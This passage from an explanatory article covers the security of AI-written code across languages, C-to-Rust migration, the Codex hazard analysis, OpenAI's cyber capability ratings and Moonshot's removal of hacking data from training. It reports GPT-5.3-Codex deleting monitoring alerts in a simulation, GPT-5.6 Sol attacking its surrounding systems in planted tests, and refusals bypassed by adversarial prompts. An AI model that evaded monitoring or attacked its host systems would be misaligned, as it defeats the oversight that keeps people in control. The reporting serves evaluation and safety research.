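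C is at a disadvantage because it provides fewer ready-made protections. To display a user's name safely on a web page, a program has to neutralise characters that a browser would treat as code. Python and Go can do this with a single function call. In C the model has to write the function itself, and it usually didn't. All the working C programs by Gemini 3.7 Flash failed this test, although the model almost never made this mistake in Go and Python.

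C poses the same hazards for every model, but some models handle them much better than others. OpenAI's models improved more in C than in any other language, and its newest ones show the smallest differences between languages of any current models in the study. The Google, Qwen, Z.ai and MiniMax models improved least in C. The security of the code therefore depends on the model's training as well as on how much the language requires a programmer to remember.

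An earlier study of GPT, Claude and Llama on the same tasks found that the overall gap between working and secure code changed similarly in all five languages, and concluded that language was not a major factor. The two rows of the table show that averages can hide large differences in opposite directions. However, some of the individual rates are based on only one or two tasks, so they reflect particular libraries more than whole languages.

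### Moving from C to Rust

Because C leaves much of the work of handling memory safely to the programmer, one option is to have models rewrite C programs in Rust. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it. An attempt to read past the end of an array normally stops the program instead of exposing the data next to the array.

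How much safer a program becomes when a model translates it from C to Rust depends on how the model translates it. Rust's `unsafe` keyword lets a programmer bypass some of the language's memory-safety protections, and the easiest way to imitate a C program closely is to use it often. Such a translation could pass every behavioural test and still keep many of the original's memory-safety risks. Vals AI's migration test included rewriting C++ programs in Rust, but its hidden tests checked only whether the translation worked, not whether it was safer.

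Rust also doesn't check for injection. A faithful translation of the C query above would remove the overflow but still let an attacker read the whole customer list. In the 2026 results, the weaknesses that kept C in last place were mostly of this kind. Rewriting in Rust therefore seems most useful for old C code written by people, which may be full of memory errors, and less useful for fixing the flaws that models put into short C functions.

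### Reviewing code in an unfamiliar language

A Python programmer can now ask a model for a program in Rust or COBOL and run it without being able to read it. Many of the flaws described here are hard to see even for someone who knows the language, because the code is missing something, such as a step that removes line breaks, and the reader has to know that it should be there.

People may also check code less carefully when a model has written it. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure, and a review which found that novices overestimate the reliability of AI output and spend less time verifying it. These results concern assistance in general and don't compare familiar with unfamiliar languages. Overconfidence probably does more harm when users can't read the code, since they are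 less likely to happen to notice a mistake.

Automated tools catch only some of the weaknesses in generated code. In one set of programs by Copilot, CodeQL found the weakness researchers were looking for in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%. Tools are also much better developed for some languages than for others. Pearce and colleagues could use CodeQL for most of their C and Python programs but had to check all the Verilog by hand because the available tools for hardware were rudimentary.

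Models can also help with reviewing. In *Poster* (2026), which covers code in nine languages, GPT-5 helped reviewers interpret the warnings from such tools, but human experts made the final decision on each program, which requires knowing the language.

Testing a finished program by attacking it depends less on the programming language. A test that enters `' OR '1'='1` into a customer search and counts the results works as well for a program in COBOL as for one in Python, just as the reward in *Agnostics* works for any language because it checks only the output. However, such tests find only the vulnerabilities that somebody thought to test for.

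Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) warned in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that developers who trusted Codex too much would overlook safety problems they would have caught when working by hand. They called this inattention "falling asleep at the wheel".

### The hazard analysis of Codex

This warning came from a wider assessment of what could go wrong if OpenAI offered Codex to the public. Khlaaf and colleagues borrowed their method from industries such as aerospace. They tested what the model could do, then listed possible harms and rated each for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

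In one sample entry from a risk assessment of Codex, a programmer's code already contains a bug, and Codex continues it with more vulnerable code. This risk was rated 2B (critical and probable), which was unacceptable under the assessment's rules. With precautions such as security scanners and training against malicious suggestions, the rating fell to 2C, a risk for senior managers to accept or reject.

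Another entry covered the possible use of Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. The rating was 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only short, tightly specified programs. It struggled to keep track of four or more related variables, and it failed at every task in which several processes had to run at once without interfering.

Codex's training languages also limited what it could do. Khlaaf and colleagues name Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby as the main ones. They note that developers usually build cryptography and concurrent systems in languages like C and C++, so Codex might be competent only at the kinds of software people write in its training languages. They expected the risk to grow as models improved. A model that can write systems software in any common language no longer has this limit.

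### From Codex to Astra

OpenAI now rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. A model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can invent and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

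The coding models approached the first threshold quickly. In capture-the-flag contests, where a contestant breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. It also rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, according to that model's system card.

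GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one simulation it set off alarms, then used a key it found in a log file to get into the monitoring system and delete the alerts, which the designers hadn't intended to be possible.

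The security company Irregular tested the same model and two earlier ones. These are the average success rates reported in the system card:

| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacking a simulated network | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The general model did at least as well as both coding models in all three tests. Irregular did not run them all in the same agent software, so small differences mean little. But the coding version also had hardly any advantage in OpenAI's own simulations, where the general GPT-5.2 completed seven of the 11 network attacks tried with both models and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. Hacking ability in this generation seems to have depended little on the extra training in code, so separating coding models would not have kept the risk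 out of the general ones.

GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concludes that the model was strong on well-defined tasks but weak at long-range planning.

Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gave an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

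OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, then released the model on 3 September. The safeguards cover misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI also ran tests with planted opportunities for a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

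OpenAI relies mainly on refusals, monitoring and restricted access to prevent misuse. These measures leave the skill in the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a programme that offers approved defenders more help than other customers get. OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, while GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These figures measure willingness to respond, so they are little evidence of how well Sol could have done the work. Refusals can also fail. In tests with prompts designed to get round them, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests and Astra refused 91.5%.

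### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on refusals or monitoring, because users can run the model on their own computers and train the refusals away. Moonshot, which planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, tried to reduce the model's hacking ability. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's reinforcement learning tasks and from the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, but kept the general coding material.

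Moonshot's filtering had a modest effect. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar model without the filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtered model therefore kept 48 points of the unfiltered model's 57.5-point gain over the previous Kimi model.

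General programming skill plausibly explains why code models can find security flaws. To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict how the code will handle an odd input, run it and revise the prediction. Debugging requires the same steps. Training a model to debug large programs therefore also teaches it most of the skills an attacker needs, even if no training example mentions an attack.

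But the result doesn't prove that general skill accounts for the whole 81%. The reports mention filtering only in the later stages of training, so the pretraining data may still have contained security articles and published attacks. In that case, some of the remaining skill would come from coverage, just as a model may know a little COBOL without special training in it. Moonshot would have to filter the pretraining data as well to find out. Comparing the new model with its predecessor wouldn't answer the question, because they differed in much more than security training.

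The 9.5-point drop also doubles the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed five independent steps, each with these failure rates, the unfiltered model would complete all five about 61% of the time and the filtered one about 35%. The gap would be much smaller for an agent that could retry failed steps.

Users may be able to restore what is missing by fine-tuning the model on security material, if its weights are open. They could also put such material in the prompt, much as a manual, a compiler and tests enabled Qwen3-Max to write Cangjie without further training. Learning to attack software differs from learning a new language, but a model that programs well and has good documentation starts from a strong position in both.

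Filtering probably works better for knowledge that programmers rarely need than for skills they use every day. Filtering also affects defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them. Moonshot itself argues that open models can help organisations secure old software that gets little attention, and a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for that.
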